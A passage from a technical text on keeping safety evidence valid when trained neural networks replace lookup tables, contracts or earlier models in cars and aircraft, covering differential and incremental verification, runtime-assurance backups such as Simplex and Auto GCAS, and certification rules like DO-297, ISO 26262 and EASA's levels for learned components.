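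The network's accuracy affects only the size of the system. If the network got half the entries wrong, the system would still give the right advice in every listed situation, because the small table would hold the correct advice for those entries.

#### Between the grid points

The table lists separate points, but aircraft can be anywhere between them. In the system for turns, 41 values cover the full circle of directions to the other aircraft, about one every 9 degrees. An aircraft 10,000 feet away and halfway between two of these directions is almost 800 feet to the side of either. A network might give the right advice at both points and the wrong advice between them, and checking only the points would not find the error.

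Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by first rounding each situation to the nearest listed point, so the network never receives an input between points. This guarantees the table's advice for the nearest point, but the original system would sometimes give different advice because it blends the scores of neighbouring points. Suppose turning left scores 0.6 and flying on scores 0.4 at one point, while at the next they score 0.1 and 0.9. For an aircraft 45% of the way to the second point, blending gives 0.375 for turning left and 0.625 for flying on, so the original system would advise flying on. Rounding gives the first point's advice, which is to turn left.

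The first Safety Net study, by Damour and colleagues in 2021, checked the regions between points instead. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, the study divided the possible situations into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes with table values as their edges. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that all the advice the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. A fast, incomplete verifier ran first, and two exact solvers then tried the boxes it left undecided. Any box without a proof went into the stored table. The two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8% and needed only 162 and 39 kilobytes of corrections, but their networks took up about 122 and 218 megabytes.

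Proofs for boxes are stronger than checks of points, but they take much more work. The 304,000 boxes covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. The complete tables that Boniol and colleagues used have twelve values for each speed and ten for the time, so covering them in the same way would take hundreds of millions of boxes.

#### When the reference is wrong or the network unnecessary

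Comparing a component with its reference can't reveal a mistake in the reference. Boniol and colleagues checked the collision-avoidance tables against ten properties that researchers had used to verify the networks. Four of the properties failed on at least one of the five tables, although researchers had proved several of those four for some of the networks. Either the tables contain bad advice or the properties specify the wrong behavior, and someone who understands the aircraft has to decide which.

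The researchers could check the tables because they had compressed them exactly, using binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that stores identical branches only once. The diagrams shrank each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, with the same advice at all of its roughly 90 million points. They also ran faster on average than the networks on every computer the researchers tried. A team that has a complete table should therefore try ordinary compression before training a network. However, the diagrams store only the final advice, so they can't blend scores between points.

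When engineers rewrite only the program that runs a trained model, the model can serve as a complete reference. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes Emerge, a tool that proves that two programs for the same language model compute the same function. It succeeded for every model in its benchmark, taking 11 seconds for one with 70 million parameters and 350 seconds for one with 12 billion. These models are far larger than the networks for which verifiers can prove much about behaviour. Proving equivalence is easier because both programs use the same weights, so the tool has to match their calculations, not find out what the model does with every input.

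None of this helps with the camera model on public roads, where there is no complete table. A stored correction would be of little use anyway, because the car will almost never receive exactly the same image twice.

### Replacing a contract

If the stand-in was a contract, the team has to check that the new camera model meets it and that the contract's assumptions still hold. The second check is easy to skip when nobody has changed the brakes or the braking logic, but the new model alone can make the assumptions false.

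A replacement may be slower, for example. The car travels at 15 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. With ten images per second, instant answers and errors of up to 3 metres, it needs a braking threshold of 29.5 metres. Suppose the new model is never more than 1 metre wrong, but takes 0.3 seconds to process each image and can't start the next until it has finished. In the worst case:

1. The obstacle is 28.5 metres away, and the model reports just over 29.5. The car doesn't brake.
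2. The camera takes the next image 0.3 seconds later, when the obstacle is 24 metres away.
3. The answer arrives after another 0.3 seconds, when the obstacle is 19.5 metres away. The car brakes and hits it.

The new model is three times as accurate and easily meets the limit on distance errors. To use it safely, the team would have to raise the threshold to 35 metres: 25 for stopping, 1 for the error and 9 for the distance travelled in 0.6 seconds. If the contract had also limited the time per answer, the team would have rejected the model, or at least known that it had to recalculate the threshold.

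A better model can also put the car in new situations. Suppose the old model often failed to report a distance in rain, and the car slowed down whenever this happened. The new model works in rain, so the car keeps its speed on wet roads, where it needs more than 25 metres to stop. The contract's assumption that the car could stop within 25 metres had held partly because the old model's failures slowed the car. The team's wet-weather tests may also give misleading results, because the test images came from a slow car and images from a faster one are more blurred.

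The team can look for such problems by driving the complete car, with the new model installed, on a closed track. It should record every quantity that appears in an assumption, such as speed, delay, braking force and how often the model reports no distance. If any of them leaves the range that the analysis assumed, the team has to repeat the part of the analysis that depends on it, even if the car stopped safely every time.

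The change can also introduce a fault. *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts* (Jaradat, 2015) describes the Clapham Junction rail crash of 1988, which killed 35 people. Workers had installed new signal wiring without properly disconnecting the old wires, and a signal failed. A forgotten stand-in that still sends distances to the braking logic could do similar harm, so the team should confirm that it has been removed.

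Jaradat attaches contracts to the parts of a safety case so that engineers can see which claims a change affects. He decides what the contracts should contain by using fault trees, which show how component failures combine into a system failure, and working out how much change each component can tolerate. Suppose the car may fail to stop for at most 10 obstacles in 100,000. If the brakes cause 1 of these failures and the camera model causes 5, the camera model's share can rise to 9 without the car missing its target. The main claim would therefore still be true with a retrained model that caused 7 failures, but not with one that caused 12.

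### Replacing an earlier model

An earlier camera model is an imperfect reference, because the team wants the new one to behave differently wherever the old one was wrong. The team can still save work by bounding how far the two models' outputs differ, reusing parts of old proofs, and looking for inputs that only the new model gets wrong.

#### Bounding the difference

Two networks f and f′ are equivalent up to ε on a set of inputs X if

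|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

Suppose the team has proved that the old model is never more than 2.5 metres wrong on some set of images, and that the new model's outputs differ from the old ones by at most 0.4 metres. Then the new model is never more than 2.9 metres wrong on those images, within the contract's limit of 3. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* uses the same reasoning to extend a property proved for a small, compressed network to the original. If the compressed network satisfies the property by a margin smaller than the difference between the networks, engineers still have to verify the original.

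When a network chooses between classes, the margin has to be twice as large. If each score can change by up to τ, the winning score may fall by τ while another rises by τ, so the lead must be more than 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives this rule for pruned networks, from which engineers have removed some connections.

Differential verification finds such bounds by analyzing both networks together. *ReluDiff* (2020) pairs each neuron of one network with its counterpart in the other and bounds their difference layer by layer. Suppose the old network multiplies an input between 0 and 10 by 2 and then by 3, and the new one multiplies it by 2.1 and then by 3.1. A verifier that analyzes the networks separately finds outputs of 0 to 60 and 0 to 65.1, so it can only guarantee that they differ by at most 65.1.

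Following the difference gives a much better bound. After the first step, the networks differ by 0.1x, which is at most 1. For the second step, write y and y′ for the two values and w and w′ for the two weights. Then

w′y′ − wy = w′(y′ − y) + (w′ − w)y.

The first term is at most 3.1 × 1 and the second at most 0.1 × 20, so the outputs differ by at most 5.1. This is exactly the difference at x = 10. If the two networks are identical, the difference starts at zero and stays there.

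*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened the bounds that ReluDiff uses at each ReLU. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes DiffRNN, an extension for networks that process sequences. In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues combined differential verification with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. They tested it on pruned networks, some of which had been trained further. The speed-ups in the table cover only cases that both tools solved.

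| Task | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the other tool | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) | 517 |
| Collision avoidance, NeuroDiff's property | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) | 43 |
| Handwritten digits, NeuroDiff's property | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) | 4.5 |

The figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on one preparatory step. It found more counterexamples for the digits, 110 against 62. Newer versions may narrow the gap in proofs.

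Teuber and colleagues found that the method does not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. When the old network is almost undecided between two classes, even a tiny difference can change the choice. They therefore propose a weaker requirement, that the new network choose the same class wherever the old one has a confidence of at least δ. A confidence of δ means that the winning score leads every other score by at least

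ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

When the old network is 99% confident, its top score leads the next by about 4.6, so the predicted class cannot change if every score moves by less than 2.3. On networks that classify particles at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The guarantee can cover large parts of the input space, but under it the new network must repeat the old one's confident mistakes.

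Speed-ups may shrink as the new weights move further from the old ones. If the team retrains from new random weights, a neuron in the new network has no natural counterpart in the old one, so tracking the difference between them gives little speed-up. *SimCert* (2026) also uses the similarity between a network and its compressed version, but it certifies a probability that they behave alike instead of guaranteeing it for every input.

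A supplier may not want to reveal a model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a supplier can prove, without disclosing the weights, that it has changed a trusted model only in a permitted way, for example by adding a correction built from two small matrices. The proof rules out larger, hidden changes, but it doesn't show that the permitted change is safe.

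#### Reusing the old proof

Branch-and-bound verifiers divide a problem into cases until they can prove each one, and they spend much of their time on attempts that fail. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that records how the verifier divided the problem for the old network and starts from that division when verifying the new one.

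In the paper's small example, the verifier computed nine bounds for the old network. Four were too loose and led to further splits, while the other five completed the proof. For the new network, IVAN can go straight to the five final cases. It can also leave out splits that had barely improved the bounds, which leaves only three bounds to compute. The proof is as strong as one from scratch because the verifier computes every bound again with the new weights. If the old splits aren't enough, the verifier splits further.

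Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to save memory. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for collision avoidance. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43. Coarser rounding reduced the benefit. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the speed-up fell from 4.4 times with 16-bit weights to 2.0 times with 8-bit weights. IVAN requires the original and updated networks to have the same architecture.

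If only the last layer changes, a formula shows when the old division is certain to work:

size of the change ≤ s / (c × η).

Here s is the margin by which the old proof met its limit, c measures how strongly the property depends on the outputs, and η is the largest possible length of the vector entering the last layer. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. With s = 2, c = 1 and η = 50, the team could change the last layer by up to 0.04 and keep the old division. A team that freezes all the other layers can run this simple test before it starts the verifier.

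Later tools reuse other parts of an earlier verification. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) stores the smallest combinations of active and inactive neurons that the solver has shown to be impossible, then checks whether they are still impossible in the compressed network. After rounding, at least 90% of the stored combinations remained valid in every case. Pruning invalidated more of them, leaving no more than 20% valid in about one case in six. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) stores similar combinations but reuses them for narrower questions about the same network. This would help if a verifier failed to prove a property for speeds up to 15 metres per second and the team then tried a limit of 12.

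*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines templates, which are ranges of values at a middle layer that a verifier has already shown to lead only to permitted outputs. If all the values in a new problem fit inside a template, the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network with a template after the second layer, this skips five-sevenths of the work for each problem that fits. If 60% of the problems fit, the total saving is 43%, minus the time spent making and checking templates. But a template wide enough for many problems leaves the signs of many ReLU inputs undetermined, which loosens the bounds until the proof fails. Templates sometimes made verification slower, so the paper's tool, FastCert, estimates whether they will help before using them.

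| Tool | What changed | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN | Rounded weights | 2.4 and 3.8 on average | The same verifier from scratch |
| MUC-G4 | Rounded weights | 14.1 on average | A plain solver |
| MUC-G4 | Pruned connections | 9.2 on average | A plain solver |
| Elsaleh and colleagues' method | A narrower question, same network | Up to 1.9 | The same verifier from scratch |
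| FastCert | A different question, same network | 1.13 on average | An earlier way of using templates |

MUC-G4's large figures come partly from its slow baseline, which Li and Li chose so that another verifier's search strategy would not affect the result. None of these experiments used a network retrained on new data, though retraining is the change the car's team will make most often. A two- to fourfold speed-up would let the team finish overnight what used to take days, but it wouldn't make a camera model verifiable if the verifier could barely handle it before.

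#### Regressions after retraining

A regression is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In the earlier example of two camera models tested on 1,000 pedestrians, comparing their answers one by one gives four groups:

| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model detects | 986 | 4 |
| Old model misses | 8 | 2 |

The new model fixed eight misses and introduced four. With 4 failures in 1,000 tests, the 95% bound from the previous section gives a regression rate of at most about 0.9%.

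The team can search for regressions in far more images than it could label. If the two models agree about whether there is an obstacle, the image can't be a regression, so people only need to check the images where they disagree. If the models disagree on 0.5% of 200,000 images, that leaves 1,000 to check. The search will not find mistakes that both models make.

Two models will almost never estimate exactly the same distance, so the team needs a different definition of regression for distances. It can count a regression whenever the old model meets the contract and the new one breaks it. With an error limit of 3 metres, an increase in error from 0.5 to 1 metre doesn't count, but an increase from 2.9 to 3.1 metres does.

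The team should then look for what the regressions have in common. If all four involve children in raincoats, retraining has probably made the model worse on that group, and the team should collect more images of them before releasing the model. The team also has to replay complete drives with both models, in case another network has learned to rely on the old model's errors.

### What to keep after each kind of change

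The table assumes that the team has kept records of what it tested and proved, and that nothing else in the car has changed.

| Type of change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A network replaces a complete lookup table | Analyses of the rest of the system that rely only on the table's outputs | Comparison with every table entry; behaviour between entries; speed and memory use |
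| A trained model replaces a perfect stub | Checks of data formats and units; tests of the brakes within the same range of commands | Every test of the whole car; braking margins, now with realistic errors |
| A trained model replaces a contract | The proof that the car is safe with any component that meets the contract | Check of the model against the contract; every assumption, including speed and delay |
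| New code runs the same model | Proofs and tests of the model's outputs, once a tool has proved the two programs equivalent | Speed, memory use and rounding on the car's computer |
| Engineers round weights or prune connections | Properties whose margin exceeds the proved difference between the networks; old case splits, as a guide | All other properties; accuracy tests; speed |
| The team retrains from the old weights | The proof about the rest of the car; old case splits, as a guide, if the architecture is the same | Proofs about the model; accuracy tests on unused images; search for regressions; drives with the whole car |
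| The team retrains from new random weights or changes the architecture | The proof about the rest of the car; labelled test images that nobody has used for training or tuning | Everything about the model, including its speed; drives with the whole car |
| The team narrows the operational design domain | Proofs that covered the wider domain | Failure rates, because the mix of situations has changed; the check that keeps the car inside the new limits |
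| The team widens the operational design domain | Proofs and tests for the old domain, within its limits | The contract's assumptions, proofs and tests for the added conditions; failure rates for the new mix |

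## Keeping the stand-in as a backup during operation

When a trained network replaces its stand-in, the team can leave the stand-in installed and return control to it whenever the network is about to do something dangerous. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Suppose the team trains a second network to control the imaginary car's speed. The network drives more smoothly than the verified conventional braking logic, but nobody can prove that it always brakes in time, so the braking logic stays in the car as a backup.

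### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, began as a way to upgrade control software without stopping the machines it controls. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a production manager who refused an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant. The last attempt to change the control program had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

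The usual protection against failures was to run the same software on several computers and follow the majority. This does not make upgrades easier. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, however good the new software is. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, its wrong output wins the vote. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Simplex uses a switch, rather than a vote, to choose between a simple controller that engineers trust and a better one that they don't. The two controllers may behave differently as long as both meet the safety requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a process used in making semiconductors.

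*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two programs that sort lists. Engineers have verified the slow program but can't verify the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and they give it a time limit. A short check then tests whether its output is in order. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program, so engineers can replace the fast program as often as they like without repeating the proof.

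Nobody can check a driving command this way, because no simple test shows whether it is the best one. Simplex instead checks whether the backup could still recover after the command. If it could, the car carries out the command, whether or not it is the best one. Sha lists three things that engineers have to verify: that faults in the untrusted component can't corrupt the backup or the switch, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the engineers have planned for.

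Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. It has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The first controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the second can keep it stable.

### When to hand over

Let S be a set of safe states that the backup can maintain, which means that if the backup takes over anywhere in S, the system stays in S. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a rule that the switch applies at every decision:

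1. Predict the state that the system will reach by the next decision if it follows the network's command.
2. If that state is in S, carry out the command.
3. Otherwise, use the backup's command.

Suppose the system is in S. If the switch accepts the network's command, the next state is in S because the switch has checked that it is. If the backup acts, the next state is in S by the definition of S. So a system that starts in S never leaves it. This proof makes no assumption about the network, so it remains valid after retraining.

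It isn't enough for S to exclude crashes. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, a car with speed v and maximum braking b is in S if

d ≥ v² / (2b).

The imaginary car needs 25 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so b is 4.5 metres per second squared. The switch makes a decision every T = 0.1 seconds. If the network proposes an acceleration a, which is negative for braking, the state at the next decision will be

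v′ = v + aT and d′ = d − vT − aT²/2,

and the switch accepts the command only if d′ ≥ v′² / (2b). At 15 metres per second, this gives:

| Proposed command | Speed at the next decision | Smallest distance at which the switch accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 15.2 m/s | 27.2 m |
| Keep the same speed | 15 m/s | 26.5 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 14.8 m/s | 25.8 m |
| Brake fully | 14.55 m/s | 25 m |

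A switch that checked only the current state would act too late. The car can still stop when the obstacle is 25.1 metres away, so the switch would leave the network in control. If the network kept the car at the same speed, the obstacle would be 23.6 metres away at the next decision, and the car would hit it at about 3.5 metres per second even with full braking.

Other delays and errors increase these distances. If the brakes respond one decision late, the switch has to check two decisions ahead, and the limit for keeping the same speed rises from 26.5 to 28 metres. If the measured distance may instead be 3 metres too long, the limit is 29.5 metres, the threshold calculated earlier for the braking logic. But a network that may accelerate needs 30.2 metres, so a fixed threshold of 29.5 metres would no longer be safe.

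### How freely the network can change

Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change the main controller, but warn that they still need some confidence in that controller. Suppose the backup fails to prevent an accident in one takeover in 1,000, perhaps because the road is icier than its designers assumed. If the backup has to take over from the network once every 1,000 hours, there will be about one accident every million hours. If it has to take over from a retrained network every 10 hours, there will be about one every 10,000 hours, although the proof hasn't changed.

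So the team has to measure the takeover rate again after each update. It also has to look at where takeovers happen, because a new network may get the car into situations that the backup handles less well.

The safety evidence for the backup itself is easier to keep valid. In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues study safety kernels, small independent mechanisms that block dangerous outputs from the rest of a system. Because a kernel depends on little else, its contract needs fewer assumptions, and fewer changes elsewhere can invalidate it.

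### Shields and assumption monitors

A shield changes individual commands instead of handing over control. It can choose the command closest to the network's proposal among those that keep the next state in S. Suppose the obstacle is 26 metres away and the network proposes keeping the same speed. A Simplex switch would brake fully, while a shield would brake at about 1.5 metres per second squared, a third of the maximum.

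But this simple shield gains very little, because a tenth of a second later the car is at the edge of S, where only full braking is acceptable. Engineers can make the braking smoother by also limiting how quickly the safety margin may shrink, so that the shield starts braking lightly from further away. Hobbs and colleagues describe a family of such filters, which intervene gradually but are more complex than a switch and generally need more computing power.

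Both methods rely on assumptions about the car and the road, and a monitor can check some of these during the drive. If the camera model's contract assumes daylight, a light sensor can detect dusk. A clock can measure how long each answer takes, and an accelerometer can show whether the brakes still slow the car as they should. Zheng and colleagues propose a monitor that first restricts individual commands, then hands over to the backup when the assumptions behind the network's use no longer hold.

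Checking the brakes matters because the backup needs them too. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so the original Simplex design no longer works for it. If worn brakes can slow the car at only 3.6 metres per second squared, it needs 31.25 metres to stop, and all the distances in the table are too short. The monitor has to detect the wear before the backup is needed.

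Many useful warning signs have no exact limit. For example, a team might find in tests that the network becomes unreliable when its reported uncertainty exceeds some value, and use that value to trigger the backup. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is based on empirical evidence and does not provide a formal guarantee.

### Backups in operation

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects F-16 fighter pilots who have lost consciousness or lost track of the ground. The pilot is the untrusted controller here. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

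In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

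The designers worked hard to keep the system from interfering. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

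Auto GCAS is good evidence that a backup can work in service, but it isn't direct evidence that one can guard a neural network, which may fail more often than a trained pilot and in different ways.

The loss of performance depends partly on how precisely the backup's limits are calculated. If engineers calculate S in advance for all conditions, they have to be cautious, so the backup sometimes takes over unnecessarily. Calculating S during operation is more precise but may overload a small computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) splits the calculation between design and operation, and allows several backups. In three runs with a limit of 1 metre on sideways deviation, the backups took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the system stayed within the limit. Three runs are too few to estimate how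 often it would fail.

### A switch that depends on the same camera

The calculation for the car assumed that the switch has the correct distance to the obstacle. If the distance comes from the camera model and the model misses a pedestrian, the switch treats the road as clear and the car drives on. Zheng and colleagues warn that when perception leaves out a pedestrian, later reasoning may be formally correct but based on a false description of the world.

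A separate sensor can solve part of this problem. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a conventional program that groups the measured points into obstacles. Under stated conditions, the program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least

kx + b,

where k and b here depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The program then detects anything at least 0.6 metres tall at 25 metres, but at 50 metres the obstacle must be at least 1.1 metres tall.

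This guarantee limits the car's speed. If the lidar measures twice a second, as in Bansal and colleagues' simulations, the car must be able to travel for half a second and then stop, all within 25 metres. With the imaginary car's brakes, it can drive no faster than 12.9 metres per second, so it has to slow down from 15 to have a guaranteed backup.

In the simulations, Bansal and colleagues made a driving network ignore a stationary obstacle and ran each combination ten times. The first backup used only the lidar and braked for anything it classified as too close. The second also used the network's estimate of the lane, and for obstacles in the next lane it only released the accelerator.

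| | Network alone | Lidar backup | Lidar backup with lane estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Average time for completed routes in that test | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

The lidar backup prevented every collision but stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine out of ten runs. The lane estimate recovered most of the lost routes but not the lost time.

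Bansal and colleagues prove that the backup can use a learned output and keep its guarantee against a failed obstacle detector if the output neither feeds into the detector nor depends on it. If the output fed into the detector, one fault could disable both the detector and the backup. In their tests, however, one network produced both the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data. Glare might spoil both at once, a case that Bansal and colleagues exclude from the guarantee.

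The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, as on a motorway with separated traffic. It does not cover a child who runs into the road.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes monitors for the taxiing task, in which a network steers an aircraft along a centre line. The monitors estimate the aircraft's position from several independent sources: satellite navigation, the aircraft's measured accelerations, and a conventional program that finds the line in camera images. In one demonstration, a network trained only on morning images had to steer in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. They can slow the aircraft as well as stop it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network more time to correct its estimate, so the aircraft stops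 on the runway less often.

### Tasks without a simple fallback

An airliner can't stop in the air the way a car can stop on an empty road. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling for aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. Even for a car, stopping may be dangerous on a busy motorway, and ghost braking is already one of the failures the team wants to prevent.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. Recognising pedestrians is a clear problem case. The lidar backup works because it only has to detect whether something is there, which is easier than identifying what it is.

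The backup may also be complicated if its plans are easy to check. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified program proposes an escape path, and a monitor checks that the path is safe and ends somewhere the vehicle can remain. If the program later fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last path that passed the check. The guarantee depends on the check and on the model of how the vehicle moves. *GURU* (2026) applies a similar division to groups of learned agents, using validated conventional programs, such as solvers, as backups.

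Some systems rely on people as a last resort. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) sets out requirements for an aircraft that a neural network flies in formation with another aircraft. If the automatic protection fails to correct a dangerous command, a safety pilot takes over. This suits a flight test better than a product, because the pilot has to pay attention all the time.

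A fallback that keeps the system safe can still make it fail its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly prevent immediate dangers such as collisions and don't check whether the vehicle can reach its remaining checkpoints with the resources it has left. Backups can also conflict with each other. In one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, an aircraft about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace might avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result.

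### Repeated switching and missed warnings

A network that keeps pushing towards the limit can cause rapid switching between the network and the backup. The backup brakes until the car is in a state where the switch returns control to the network, the network accelerates, and the backup brakes again a tenth of a second later. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out machinery, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant. Hard braking several times a second could also confuse the driver behind.

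The usual remedy is to keep the backup in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The car might brake until it has stopped, or until the obstacle is 5 metres further away than necessary. A longer takeover reduces the switching but lowers performance more, and after a false alarm the car brakes unnecessarily for longer.

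Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which estimate whether an image resembles the network's training data, have a similar trade-off. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector recognises 90% of those. It misses one image in 10,000, or about one every 17 minutes at ten images per second. If it also rejects 1% of ordinary images, it raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. A stricter setting would miss fewer unfamiliar images but raise more false alarms.

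A detector of this kind is a poor choice as the only trigger for the backup, because a familiar-looking image can cause a mistake and not every missed image leads to one. Cofer uses one for the less critical decision of whether the network may resume normal operation after the aircraft has slowed or stopped. If the detector wrongly accepts an image, the monitors based on satellite navigation and acceleration can still stop the aircraft before it leaves the taxiway.

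## What certification bodies accept at each stage

An authority can accept evidence about a part long before it approves the product that will contain it. The supplier can then reuse that evidence in later applications, but its acceptance does not permit anyone to fly an aircraft or sell a machine. For the imaginary braking car, accepting a part would resemble accepting the conditional claim that the car is safe if the camera model meets its contract. The authority could approve the final claim only for the finished car.

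### What a supplier can obtain for a part

Modern airliners run many functions, such as cockpit displays and fuel management, on shared computers. DO-297, aviation's guidance for these systems since 2005, lets an applicant gain acceptance in steps. The authority can first accept a module, such as the computer with its operating system, then an application that runs on it, then the combined system on a test bench. Each acceptance earns credit towards certification. Three further tasks cover the system as installed in a particular aircraft, later changes, and the reuse of accepted parts.

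An accepted module comes with limits on its use, for example on temperature or the memory each program may take. An aircraft maker that stays within the limits can reuse much of the module's evidence, but it still has to show that the computer, the programs and the aircraft are safe together, for the reason Rushby illustrated with Concorde's tyres. DO-297 has no special rules for neural networks, so a network would also have to satisfy the rules for aircraft software, which is most of the difficulty.

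Suppliers to the car industry often build a part before they know which car will use it. Under ISO 26262, the main standard covering dangerous faults in a car's electronics and software, such a part is a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the requirements it expects the car to place on the part, then develops and tests the part against them. For a camera model, the supplier might assume that the car drives only in daylight and can tolerate a distance error of 3 metres.

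The car maker then has to compare every assumption with the real car. If the car can tolerate an error of only 2 metres, the supplier's tests are still correct, but they verify the wrong requirement. Someone has to improve the model, change the car or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by malfunctions, but a camera model can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning in the usual sense. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a system works as built but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before a subject is ready for a full standard. Private assessors can certify a part against ISO 26262, but their certificate doesn't permit anyone to sell a car. In Europe an authority has to approve the vehicle type, while in the United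 States the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles.

European machinery law makes the same distinction. Under the Machinery Directive, which a new regulation is due to replace in January 2027, a robot arm that can't do any specific job by itself is partly completed machinery. Its maker supplies a declaration of incorporation, which lists the safety requirements the arm already meets and forbids its use until the finished machine complies with the law. The company that builds the arm into a machine such as a welding station has to assess the whole station, and only the station gets the CE mark for machinery.

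### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation gives each item of software or hardware a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. In a concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, said which levels it would initially accept for items in a learned component:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Trained on labelled data | Trained on unlabelled data |
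|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | No | No |
| B | Hazardous | No | No |
| C | Major | Yes | No |
| D | Minor | Yes | Yes |

EASA said it set the limits because there was little operational experience with its new guidance and no accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It promised to revisit the limits as experience grows.

Christensen and colleagues report that learned components have also fitted existing development processes up to level C in selected applications, including airport sign recognition. They consider the standard methods insufficient above that level. These were research demonstrations, and none amounts to a certificate.

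Aircraft designers can sometimes give an item a lower level if an independent item protects against its failure. EASA doesn't allow this reduction for items inside a learned component, so designers can't use it to get around the limits. A verified backup like the one in the previous section may make the aircraft safer, but it wouldn't lower a network from level B to level C.

#### The W-shaped process

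Conventional aircraft development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's process for learned components adds a second V in the middle, making a W. In the added part, engineers prepare the data, train the model and verify it, then convert it into the version that runs on the aircraft and verify that too.

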